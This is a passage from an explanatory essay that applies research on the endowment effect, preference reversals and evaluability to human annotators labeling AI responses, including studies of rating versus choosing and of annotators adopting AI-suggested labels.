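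Plott and Zeiler tried to remove such mistakes in their 2005 paper, *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*. They explained the pricing procedure at length, gave people paid practice with it and kept answers anonymous. When people then priced mugs, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept was gone.

Bargaining habits may have had more influence on mug prices than on token prices, because each student's form stated what a token was worth, but students had to work out a mug's value for themselves. The token markets may therefore not rule this explanation out, even though students priced tokens sensibly under the same rules.

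Confusion about prices can't explain Knetsch's swaps, because they didn't involve prices. In 2007, Plott and Zeiler argued that the procedure in such experiments might itself influence people. Someone who receives a mug from an experimenter may suspect that it is the better of the two objects, or may feel ungrateful swapping it in public. When Plott and Zeiler removed these cues, people no longer favored the object they had started with. This challenge matters more for preference labels than the one about prices, because annotators choose between responses rather than pricing them. They may also take the words "current answer" as a hint that the response is better.

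Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, pointed out that Plott and Zeiler had collected data on lotteries as well as mugs but left the lottery data out of their 2005 article. Those data showed a persistent gap between selling and buying prices. Isoni and colleagues then ran their own experiment and again found no gap for mugs and a clear one for lotteries. If the training had corrected a general misunderstanding of prices, it should have removed the gap for both.

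Plott and Zeiler replied that the lotteries had been the training. In a working paper, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), they acknowledged that their original abstract could mislead readers but denied claiming to remove every gap. They also argued that many people in Isoni and colleagues' experiment were still confused. Some of the practice lotteries paid a fixed sum, so the right price was obvious, yet about 23% of the prices people gave for them were irrational, compared with about 3% in Plott and Zeiler's own data.

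Plott and Zeiler also noticed that people seemed to form different beliefs about a lottery depending on whether they were selling or buying it. In Isoni and colleagues' data, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the top prize and 1.8% were at or below the bottom one. For buying prices, the shares were 3.8% and 14%. Plott and Zeiler suggest that sellers tend to expect the good outcome and buyers the bad one, though they call this a conjecture. Most prices were far from these extremes, so the evidence covers a small share of the answers.

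In their 2011 reply, Plott and Zeiler concluded that all the mug data counted against the endowment effect as a feature of people's preferences. That claim became harder to defend after Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's 2005 result. Economists have found the gap many times under ordinary procedures, but it is less certain that the gap disappears under Plott and Zeiler's. Plott and Zeiler's work is still good evidence that procedural details can change the result, and annotation companies control many such details.

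Part of the disagreement is about what to call the effect. Plott and Zeiler accept that receiving and owning an object can give it special features that a person values, which they call enhancement, but they deny that this is loss aversion. A developer whose users favor their own drafts gets the same shifted labels under either explanation, though the explanation would affect which remedies work.

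### Experience and expectations

The economist John List tested the endowment effect at trading shows for sports memorabilia, where he gave people one collectible and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Ordinary collectors seldom accepted, but dealers traded about as often as standard economic theory predicts. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, experienced traders again showed little or no endowment effect, although they didn't deal in either.

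Practice within a single experiment does much less to reduce the endowment effect. In the mug markets, the gap between owners' and buyers' prices stayed about the same over four or five rounds. List's traders had far more experience, but people who become dealers may have been less attached to their possessions from the start. Annotators who compare hundreds of responses a week are closer to the dealers in practice than to the students in the mug markets. But they rarely learn whether a choice was good, whereas a dealer who refuses good trades loses money.

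Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed that a person's reference point is what they recently expected to have, which may differ from what they own. This would explain the behavior of both groups. A student who receives a mug expects to take it home and treats a swap as a loss, while a dealer expects to sell their goods and so doesn't treat a trade that way. If they are right, an annotator who expects most current answers to be replaced should show little or no incumbent shift.

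Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster found support for this idea in an experiment that gave students a mug and told them how likely they were to get a chance to swap it. Students who thought a swap was unlikely were more inclined to keep the mug. Later tests have given the theory less support. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, ran two laboratory experiments to test whether expectations could explain Knetsch's result and found little evidence that they could.

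*Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports a test in which the experimenters sometimes forced owners to exchange their object. In theory, as a forced exchange becomes more likely, owners should think they are less likely to keep the object and become more willing to trade it. This could erase or even reverse the endowment effect. The results consistently contradicted that prediction, so telling annotators that most incumbents will be replaced is an unreliable way to remove the shift toward the incumbent.

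### Whether prices measure loss aversion

Even where the gap between selling and buying prices is real, it may have little to do with losing an object. Isoni (2011), in *The willingness-to-accept/willingness-to-pay disparity in repeated markets*, suggests that people compare a price with the one they expect and especially dislike a bad deal. Sellers then ask for more and buyers offer less, even if neither cares much about the mug. If so, the gap should disappear on a labeling screen, where nothing has a price. But a dislike of bad deals can't explain why so few students swapped mugs for chocolate, so it explains at most part of the evidence.

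Uncertainty can also produce a gap between selling and buying prices. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* describes an experiment with objects whose monetary value the researchers had set. The gap generally grew as people became less certain of what an object was worth. Letting people renegotiate afterward reduced the gap when it came from uncertainty about value. If the same holds for annotators, letting them revise labels later might weaken the incumbent's advantage.

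If loss aversion caused the endowment effect, people who are more averse to losses should show a larger gap between their selling and buying prices. Jonathan Chapman and co-authors tested this in large surveys of US adults and found little or no relationship between loss aversion and the gap. Their surveys used lotteries, though, and the dispute between Plott and Zeiler and their critics suggests that the effect may differ between lotteries and mugs.

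The marketing researchers Gal and Rucker have argued more broadly that psychologists invoke loss aversion too readily. Gal instead proposes inertia, meaning that a person without a clear preference has no reason to act and so leaves things as they are. In Knetsch's third class, the split between mug and chocolate was nearly even, as one would expect if many students hardly cared which they got. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins agrees that the endowment effect is weak evidence for loss aversion because it has several possible explanations, but notes that other findings also support loss aversion. Inertia is harder to reconcile with the mug prices, because a student who doesn't care much about mugs should sell one for $5 if a comparable student, given a free choice between a mug and money, prefers any amount above about $3.

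### Predictions for annotators and for owners of a draft

These explanations make different predictions for an annotator who owns neither response and for a user whose own draft a chatbot offers to replace.

| Explanation | Annotator who owns neither response | User with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, if ownership sets the reference point | No shift | Favors the draft if the replacement removes something of value |
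| Loss aversion, if a label can set the reference point | Favors the incumbent if the challenger removes something of value | Favors the draft if the replacement removes something of value |
| Confusion about prices, or dislike of a bad deal | No shift | No shift |
| Hints from the procedure | Favors whichever response the screen seems to recommend | Favors whichever text the tool seems to recommend |
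| Expectations | Favors the incumbent only after expecting it to stay | Favors the draft less after asking for a rewrite |
| Uncertainty about value | Favors the incumbent when quality is hard to judge | Favors the draft when quality is hard to judge |
| Inertia | Favors the incumbent in close calls, if keeping it takes no action | Favors the draft in close calls |

The mug experiments probably greatly overstate the endowment effect for annotators. Annotators don't keep either answer, and people in the markets showed almost no endowment effect for objects they held only to exchange. Any loss aversion would have to come from a label that leads annotators to treat the current answer as their reference point. This is plausible, since people answering the job question adopted an imaginary job as their reference point. But annotators could also favor the incumbent without any loss aversion, because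 they take something on the screen as a hint or are unsure which answer is correct.

A developer could separate some of these explanations by varying the challenger. One challenger would add a useful sentence to the incumbent and remove nothing, and another would add the same sentence but cut one that annotators value. Loss aversion predicts that the incumbent label will help an answer only against the second challenger. If annotators take the label as a recommendation, it should help against both. The developer would need to keep the added sentence very short, because some annotators will count a longer answer as a loss of brevity.

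Users who have written a draft are much more like the mug owners. They will probably send the text, and a replacement may remove a joke or phrase they like. The students in Knetsch's first class had held their mugs only long enough to fill in a questionnaire. Someone who has spent an hour on an email has more reason to be attached to it than the students had to their mugs, although no mug experiment measures how much more.

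Other features of the situation make users less likely to keep the draft. A user who asks for a rewrite has already decided that the draft needs work and expects a new version. Most writing tools also let people restore the old text, so accepting the replacement is less final than trading away a mug. Users who do keep the draft may be responding to things they know and an annotator doesn't, such as who will read it and what the last email said, rather than showing an endowment effect. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to give the same background to people who didn't write the draft and compare their choices with the users'.

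The way the developer asks for feedback could also hide the effect. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman, which Kahneman and colleagues describe in their review, half of a class of 63 students received a pen and the others a token for an unspecified gift. All the students then ranked six possible gifts, including the pen, by attractiveness, and finally chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who already had a pen, 56% chose it, compared with 24% of the rest. Yet the pen owners hadn't ranked pens as more attractive than the other students had. If users treat their drafts the same way, they may rate a chatbot's version as highly as anyone else would and still refuse to let it replace their own.

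## Preference reversals when the question changes from rating to choosing

Psychologists have studied a sharper version of the pen owners' conflict between ranking and choosing, called a preference reversal, in which people rank A above B when asked one way and B above A when asked another. An annotator could score the long rice answer higher and then pick the short one, even if the screen labels neither as current.

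A developer who converts scores into preference labels treats rating and choosing as equivalent questions, and so relies on procedure invariance. Whether two questions are equivalent is often debatable, but gambles offer a fairly clear case. Someone who would rather play one bet than another should also demand more money to give it up.

### Two bets with the same average payoff

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

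- The likely bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The likely bet pays (0.99 × 4) − (0.01 × 1) = $3.95 on average, and the long shot pays (0.33 × 16) − (0.67 × 2) = $3.94. A person can sensibly prefer either, but should put the higher price on the one they prefer.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a likely bet and a long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The students chose the likely bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. They rarely chose the long shot and put a higher price on the likely bet.

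| Experiment | Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

People also make careless mistakes, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether mistakes alone could produce these figures. They supposed that a student truly prefers the likely bet with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that consistently favor the likely bet, d the share that consistently favor the long shot, and b and c the two kinds of reversal in the table. The error rates cancel out, which leaves:

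p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 8.5% and d was 45.9%, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no combination of error rates fits the results.

Ownership probably contributed to the reversals. Students who named selling prices for the long shots asked an average of $3.56 more than the expected payoff. In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet, and their prices for the long shots averaged four cents below the expected payoff. The two experiments used different bets, but the contrast fits the usual gap between sellers and buyers. Reversals were less common with buying prices, though the predicted kind was still about twice as common as its opposite.

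The third experiment used real money and only 14 students, who made each decision three times with reminders of their earlier answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to resolve the conflict in their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after the interviewer explained how someone could exploit them.

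In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student chose the likely bet over the long shot three times but in the end priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. A trader who owned both bets could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the likely bet, which the student prefers, and then buy the likely bet back for 400. The trader would own both bets again and be 150 points richer.

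The other two students kept all their answers and insisted that the answers reflected their true feelings. If they were right, neither a choice nor a price is the true preference, and a developer can't recover a true preference by cleaning up the data. Most of the others accepted that something was wrong, although the interviewer was pushing them to.

### Incentives, and which answer goes wrong

Economists were reluctant to accept the finding because it threatened any theory in which people have a stable order of preferences. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it, at least as it applied to economics. They considered many explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and students' suspicion of psychologists. Students whose payment depended on their answers reversed their preferences at least as often as students who received a flat fee.

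In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause of preference reversals by asking people to compare each bet with a fixed sum of money between the two prices. For example, if someone chose the likely bet but priced it at $3.75 and the long shot at $6, the experimenter would ask them to choose between each bet and $5.

- If the person would rather have $5 than the long shot, $6 was too high a price for it.
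- If the person would rather have the likely bet than $5, $3.75 was too low a price for that bet.
- If the person prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the likely bet, the prices were sound. The choices themselves go in a circle, because this person also prefers the likely bet to the long shot.

Only about 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. In about two-thirds, people overpriced the long shot and priced the likely bet consistently with their choices. Most people's choices therefore followed a consistent order of preference, and asking them for prices distorted it.

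This result is mildly reassuring for developers who collect choices. But it uses choices as the standard for judging prices, so it can't show that choices are themselves undistorted.

### Attributes that resemble the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. When people choose, there is no such starting point. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, proposed more generally that people give an attribute more weight when it resembles the answer they have to give. Prices and winnings are both in dollars, so winnings count for more when people set a price than when they choose.

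They tested the rule on 77 students who saw two facts about each of 12 large companies, its market value in 1986 and its rank by profit in 1987. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups should have put the companies in the same order. In pairs where one company had the higher 1986 value and the other had the better profit rank, students who predicted dollars favored the company with the higher value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students who predicted ranks.

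Part of this gap probably comes from using the matching number as a starting point. In a related study, students didn't have to produce a number, only pick which of two classmates would do better in a history course. Students who predicted which classmate would get the higher grade favored the one with the better previous grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% for students who predicted which would have the higher class rank.

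The rule has also failed at least one large test. An influential 1993 study suggested that good features weigh more when people choose an option and bad features weigh more when they reject one. *Accentuation and compatibility* describes a close replication with 1,026 people, which found no overall effect. Two of the eight problems gave results like the original, two gave the opposite, and four showed no effect. The evidence for the rule is better for numerical answers than for verbal ones, so it offers little basis for predicting how annotators decide which response to keep and which to discard.

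### Choosing and matching

In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. In one problem, a road safety program would reduce casualties to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked the more expensive program. Others saw the same figures without the $55 million and filled in the cost that would make the two programs equally good. Nearly all of them wrote less than $55 million, which implies that they would have preferred the cheaper program if the other cost $55 million.

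Most people consider saving lives the more important attribute, and it influenced their choices more than their matches. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other methods. People gave the most important attribute more weight when they chose an option, or said how strongly they preferred it, than when they matched options or put a money value on them. Ratings fell in between. Converting ratings to preference labels should therefore cause smaller distortions than converting prices would.

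*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that preferences reverse because the tasks have different goals. People who have to tell two options apart look for a decisive reason, usually the most important attribute. The less important attribute counts for more when they have to make the options equal, because they then weigh one attribute against the other.

Editing a draft until it is acceptable resembles matching more than choosing. The editor adjusts a text until it meets a standard, and doesn't have to name a winner. If the same explanation applies to text, edits will give less weight than choices do to whatever annotators consider most important. Suppose that for the rice question this is detail, because the details include how to avoid food poisoning. As before, the long answer is worth 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, and the short answer is worth 1 and 3. This time the two attributes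 have weights that add up to 1:

value = w × detail + (1 − w) × brevity

If w is 0.6 when the annotator chooses, the long answer is worth 2.2 and the short one 1.8, so the annotator picks the long answer. If w falls to 0.4 when the same annotator edits, the values swap, and the annotator shortens the long answer. The developer would then have one record in which the long answer won and another in which a shorter version replaced it.

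These weights are invented, and the prediction comes from tasks in which people fill in a single number. An editor can change several attributes at once, and may stop early because typing takes effort. Editing might also favor wording and length because they are easy to change, while correcting a fact may require research. A fair test would give comparable annotators the same pairs of responses, ask some to choose the better one, and ask others to edit one response until it is exactly as good as the other.

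### One at a time or side by side

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students saw two bets together when choosing but one at a time when pricing, so the number of bets shown changed along with the question. One student noticed this and said a bet's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied this difference separately. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes one of the standard examples, a choice between a dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover and a like-new one with 10,000 entries. People who see only one dictionary tend to value the intact one more highly, but people who see both prefer the one with more entries.

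In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) argued that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. The number of entries starts to matter when people can compare it with that of a second dictionary.

The effect can make people value a larger set less than part of it. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones, and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) summarizes a replication with 403 people. In separate evaluations, people again favored the option with less, by 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations in three studies. The evidence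 that this preference reversed in side-by-side evaluations was weaker.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports experiments that independently varied the question and the number of gambles in view. People who evaluated gambles separately preferred the riskier ones, whether they chose or named a price. People who evaluated them jointly preferred the safer ones either way. This suggests that the classic reversal depends heavily on how many gambles are in view. Joint or separate viewing can't be the only cause of reversals, because the students who made predictions about companies all judged them one at a time, and their predictions still differed depending on the scale they used.

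An annotator who sees one answer about storing rice can easily judge its tone and spelling, but will find it harder to tell whether it omits something or gives the wrong storage time. If a second answer gives a different time, the annotator at least has a reason to check. Annotators who compare answers side by side therefore probably give more weight to completeness and accuracy, but only when one answer reveals a problem in the other.

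Side-by-side comparison can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter to a chatbot's users, who usually see one answer. In an experiment listed on FORRT's replication-tracking page *Distinction Bias*, people imagined selling different numbers of copies of a book. Those who compared sales of 80 and 160 copies expected a larger difference in happiness than appeared between people who considered each number alone. FORRT records the replication as mixed overall. Still, developers have some reason to collect separate ratings when they want to predict user satisfaction, and to show pairs when they want to catch errors.

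### Ratings and rankings of AI responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared rating with choosing on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the pairs and picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers combined three workers' judgments for each item and converted the scores into preferences, so a 5 for the first response and a 4 for the second became a preference for the first.

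The converted scores matched the direct comparisons for 40.6% of pairs, which is the basis for the study's main finding that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time. That figure includes pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs.

| Annotators | Same result | Tie under one method only | Opposite winners |
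|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, different people for each method | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, same people for both methods | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The share of pairs with opposite winners understates the problem in one respect, because it counts pairs that tied under either method and so could not reverse. Among the pairs in Bansal and colleagues' human data that had a winner under both methods, the winners differed about a third of the time.

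Much of this may be disagreement between people, since different workers gave the ratings and the rankings. When Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's rankings with the combined rankings of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and rankings in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the table combines three people's judgments on both sides, which should reduce noise and raise agreement. Even so, the 60% headline figure mostly reflects ties and ordinary differences of opinion.

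Bansal and colleagues also asked for scores from 1 to 7 while showing both responses. These scores disagreed with the scores given to each response alone on 58% of 500 comparisons. This is the closest parallel to Hsee's work, because the scale stayed the same and only the number of responses in view changed. But they do not report how many of these disagreements involved ties, so the share of outright reversals could be much smaller.

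Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, controlled for differences between people by having each participant both rate and choose between the same responses at different times. The participants were 33 graduate students, who judged 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. A student's ratings, converted to preferences, matched that student's choices 60% of the time and favored the opposite response 12% of the time. When two students judged the same pair of responses side by side, they gave the same answer 59% of the time and picked opposite responses 19% of the time.

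The students agreed with themselves across the two methods only a little more than they agreed with one another. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two methods may measure different things, but students who changed their minds between sessions would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to repeat one method with the same students and see how often their answers changed.

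Reversals in these two studies also lack the telling imbalance in Lichtenstein and Slovic's data. The order of the responses was unrelated to their content, so reversals should split about evenly whether people were careless or systematic. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, the split was 7.8% to 6.4%. A better analysis would sort each pair by an attribute such as length and test whether longer responses do better under one method.

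Bansal and colleagues are unclear about which attributes people favor when rating and when comparing. In their abstract, they say that people rate dense responses higher but favor accuracy when comparing two responses. But in one of their worked examples, the people who compared the responses favored the dense one, and the people who rated them marked it down for its density.

Ratings and choices agree far better when people give both in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses on several five-point scales and then immediately said which was better and by how much. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The annotators could see both responses and had just scored them, so they may have chosen to be consistent. Averaging the three most similar judgments for each pair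 also removed much of the noise.

In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still preferred one response overall. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices capture differences too small to show up on a five-point scale. But their method probably inflates the figure, because annotators couldn't declare a tie between valid responses. Up to five people judged each pair. If five people pick at random between calling one response "slightly better" and calling the other so, at least three must agree, so averaging the three most similar judgments always produces a winner.

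Whether feedback is collected as ratings or rankings also affects trained models and developers' opinions of them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each new prompt, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and a reward model selected the best. People then judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, selecting answers with the rankings model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the ratings model raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the rankings model and 5 with the ratings model. A developer who tested only with direct comparisons would therefore think rankings were clearly the better training data, even though testing with scores shows almost no difference.

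### Why a reversal is not a bias toward the incumbent

No response in these AI studies carried a mark as the current one, so none of the disagreements can be an incumbent shift. Changing the method and marking an incumbent also have different effects in theory. In a simple model, the log-odds of choosing the long rice answer over the short one are:

(weight of detail × difference in detail) + (weight of brevity × difference in brevity) + δ

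Changing from rating to choosing alters the weights. If detail gains weight, the long answer benefits whether it is the incumbent or the challenger. The last term is δ when the long answer is the incumbent and −δ when the short answer is. Its size may depend on the texts, as it does under loss aversion, but it favors whichever answer is marked as the incumbent.

The studies show that a developer can't assume a label will stay the same when the method of collecting it changes. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of marking a response as the incumbent, because screens that do so often change the method too. An annotator who decides whether a replacement is acceptable judges one response against a standard. A ChatGPT user whose earlier answer disappeared on regeneration had to judge the new one almost on its own, with only a memory of the earlier one for comparison.

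Suppose such a screen gives more weight to tidy formatting, which is easy to judge without a comparison, and less to accuracy. If challengers are usually tidier but less accurate, they will win more often than in a fresh pairwise choice, and the annotators will appear biased against the incumbent. If incumbents are usually tidier, the same annotators will appear to have a status quo bias. Either result could occur even if the word "current" had no effect.

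## How annotators treat an answer that is already filled in

Researchers have also tested how annotators respond when an answer is already filled in. Participants in these experiments label data, such as the topic of a quotation or whether a number is correct. They don't choose between two AI responses, so the experiments don't measure the incumbent shift. The experiments are still closer to preference labeling than those with mugs and gambles, because participants do ordinary annotation work and the researchers control what is on the screen when they start.

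A suggested label is a stronger hint than the word "current" because it gives the annotator an answer to the question on the screen. Marking the long rice answer as current doesn't indicate which answer is better. In preference data, the nearest equivalent to a suggested label would be a form on which an AI model had already ticked the long answer as better.

### Suggested labels for quotations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators, recruited through the paid-research website Prolific, produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19. They ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as family and friends as an influence on a health decision.

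A control group worked without help. The other groups saw labels chosen by OpenAI's GPT-4, in one of three formats:

- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlights on the form itself, over the labels GPT-4 had chosen

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also given, counting a label as theirs only if enough of the five had ticked it.

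| Votes needed | No suggestions | With suggestions, depending on format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The effect wasn't specific to GPT-4. When the plain list came from Meta's Llama 3.1, the shares were 65%, 53% and 30%.

The jump from 40% to more than 80% probably overstates how far individual annotators moved, because a majority vote can magnify a shift that the voters share. If five annotators each independently have a 45% chance of ticking a label, at least three will tick it 41% of the time, and if each annotator's chance rises to 70%, that figure rises to 84%. Some labels are more obvious than others, so these individual chances are only illustrative. A developer who takes majority votes on preference labels could magnify a shift toward the incumbent in the same way.

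Unanimity was highest when the form highlighted the suggested labels. In that condition, 38% of the suggested labels were given by all five annotators, compared with 8% in the control group. Listing the suggestions without highlighting them raised the share to at least 28%, so most of the increase came from showing suggestions at all.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators in the control group spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 66 seconds for those who saw highlights and about 78 for those who saw GPT-4's lists. Everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small test with the opposite result, in which two annotators took about 50% longer to label the emotions in short texts when they couldn't see a model's labels.

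In Schroeder and colleagues' study, annotators who had suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. But they failed the researchers' test questions on basic understanding about as often as the control group did.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. In the control group, a majority of annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data. With GPT-4's list on the screen, a majority found 19. The experiment doesn't show which count is better, because the labels depend on interpretation and there was no answer key.

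### Checking numbers from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task that did have an answer key. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and the annotator either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves, so they could control which ones contained errors. They randomly varied three things:

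- whether an annotator who marked a figure as wrong also had to type in the right one
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of annotators would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggested figures were wrong and three were right. An annotator can make two kinds of mistake. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator accepts, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that the annotator rejects. If u is undercorrection and o is overcorrection, then:

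accuracy = 1 − (4u + 3o) / 7

Requiring a replacement figure made annotators reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. The paper's abstract emphasizes the rise in undercorrection, as does the abstract that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. A reader could easily conclude from these abstracts that the requirement made the labels less accurate.

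Neither of two analyses found that requiring annotators to supply a replacement lowered their accuracy. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). A regression that adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent found no change. The simple comparison is arguably the better guide, because the requirement may have affected how long people spent, in which case adjusting for time could hide part of its effect.

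Under the formula, accuracy can rise even when annotators accept more errors. If undercorrection rose by two percentage points, for example, a two-point gain in accuracy would require overcorrection to fall by about seven. The same changes would have slightly reduced accuracy if six of the seven suggestions had been wrong. An unusually hard table may also have contributed to the gain. Only 21% of annotators judged the suggested figure for BlackBerry correctly, because doing so took specialist knowledge of emissions reporting. The figure was right, so anyone who accepted it to avoid typing would have counted as accurate.

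Early errors had no meaningful effect on how annotators treated later suggestions, and the bonus had little effect on anything. Annotators may already have been trying hard, or the bonus may have been too small. The bonus also couldn't give them knowledge they lacked. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules.

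Annotators' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about AI. The more skeptical ones caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones, and they were more accurate overall. Their advantage depended on how many of the suggestions were wrong, since skepticism helps less when most are right. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't capture.

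Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment shows how conditions around a suggestion change the way people treat it, but not how much the suggestion itself changed the labels. Schroeder and colleagues had such a group but no answer key, so neither experiment measures how much accuracy annotators gain or lose by seeing a suggestion.

### Effort, trust, anchoring and useful information

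An annotator may keep a suggested answer because it saves effort, because they trust its source, because seeing it first shifts their judgment toward it, or because it contains useful information. Developers should want to preserve the influence of useful information, so it matters why an annotator kept the answer.

The replacement requirement is good evidence that effort plays a part. It gave annotators no information about whether a figure was right, yet they rejected fewer figures when rejecting one meant more typing. Requiring a written reason for choosing the challenger, but not for keeping the incumbent, could have the same effect on preference labels.

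Some developers try to make accepting a suggested answer take as much work as changing it. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which human reviewers see labels suggested by an AI judge. Reviewers can't just approve or reject the suggestion and have to select a label from the full set of options. This probably prevents some careless approval, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also had to work through all the options when the suggestions appeared as a list, and they still adopted most of the suggestions.

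The effect of trust in the source is harder to isolate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them, and notes that it seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The link between attitudes and undercorrection suggests that trust in AI matters, but Schroeder and colleagues found high uptake whether or not the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. Annotators who saw no disclosure may have guessed the source, or trusted the researchers to provide sensible suggestions.

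Beck and colleagues' annotators did not lose trust in a system after it gave three wrong figures in a row, perhaps because many of them failed to notice the errors. People don't accept every suggestion, though. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), non-expert students corrected a large number of the labels a model had suggested.

Psychologists call it anchoring when a value people have already seen pulls their judgment toward it, even if they have no particular reason to trust it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) looked for this effect among five MIT students with months of experience labeling grammar. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected another student's labels, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyzes grammar. The students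 didn't know where the labels came from, and they had to mark each word as approved or changed, which made it harder to approve labels passively.

Both parsers got about 82% of words right when scored against the labels that began with a human. Each parser scored about 88% or 89% against corrected versions of its own output, and about 85% against corrected versions of the other's. The students evidently left many labels as they found them. Students who hadn't worked on a sentence then compared its versions wherever they differed, again without knowing the sources. They preferred the version that began with a human between 57% and 64% of the time, depending on the parser and the kind of label.

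Effort could have contributed to this result, since changing a label took more typing than approving it. Trust in AI can't easily explain it, because the students didn't know which labels came from a program. Useful information in the labels can't fully explain it either, because the labels the students approved were, on balance, worse.

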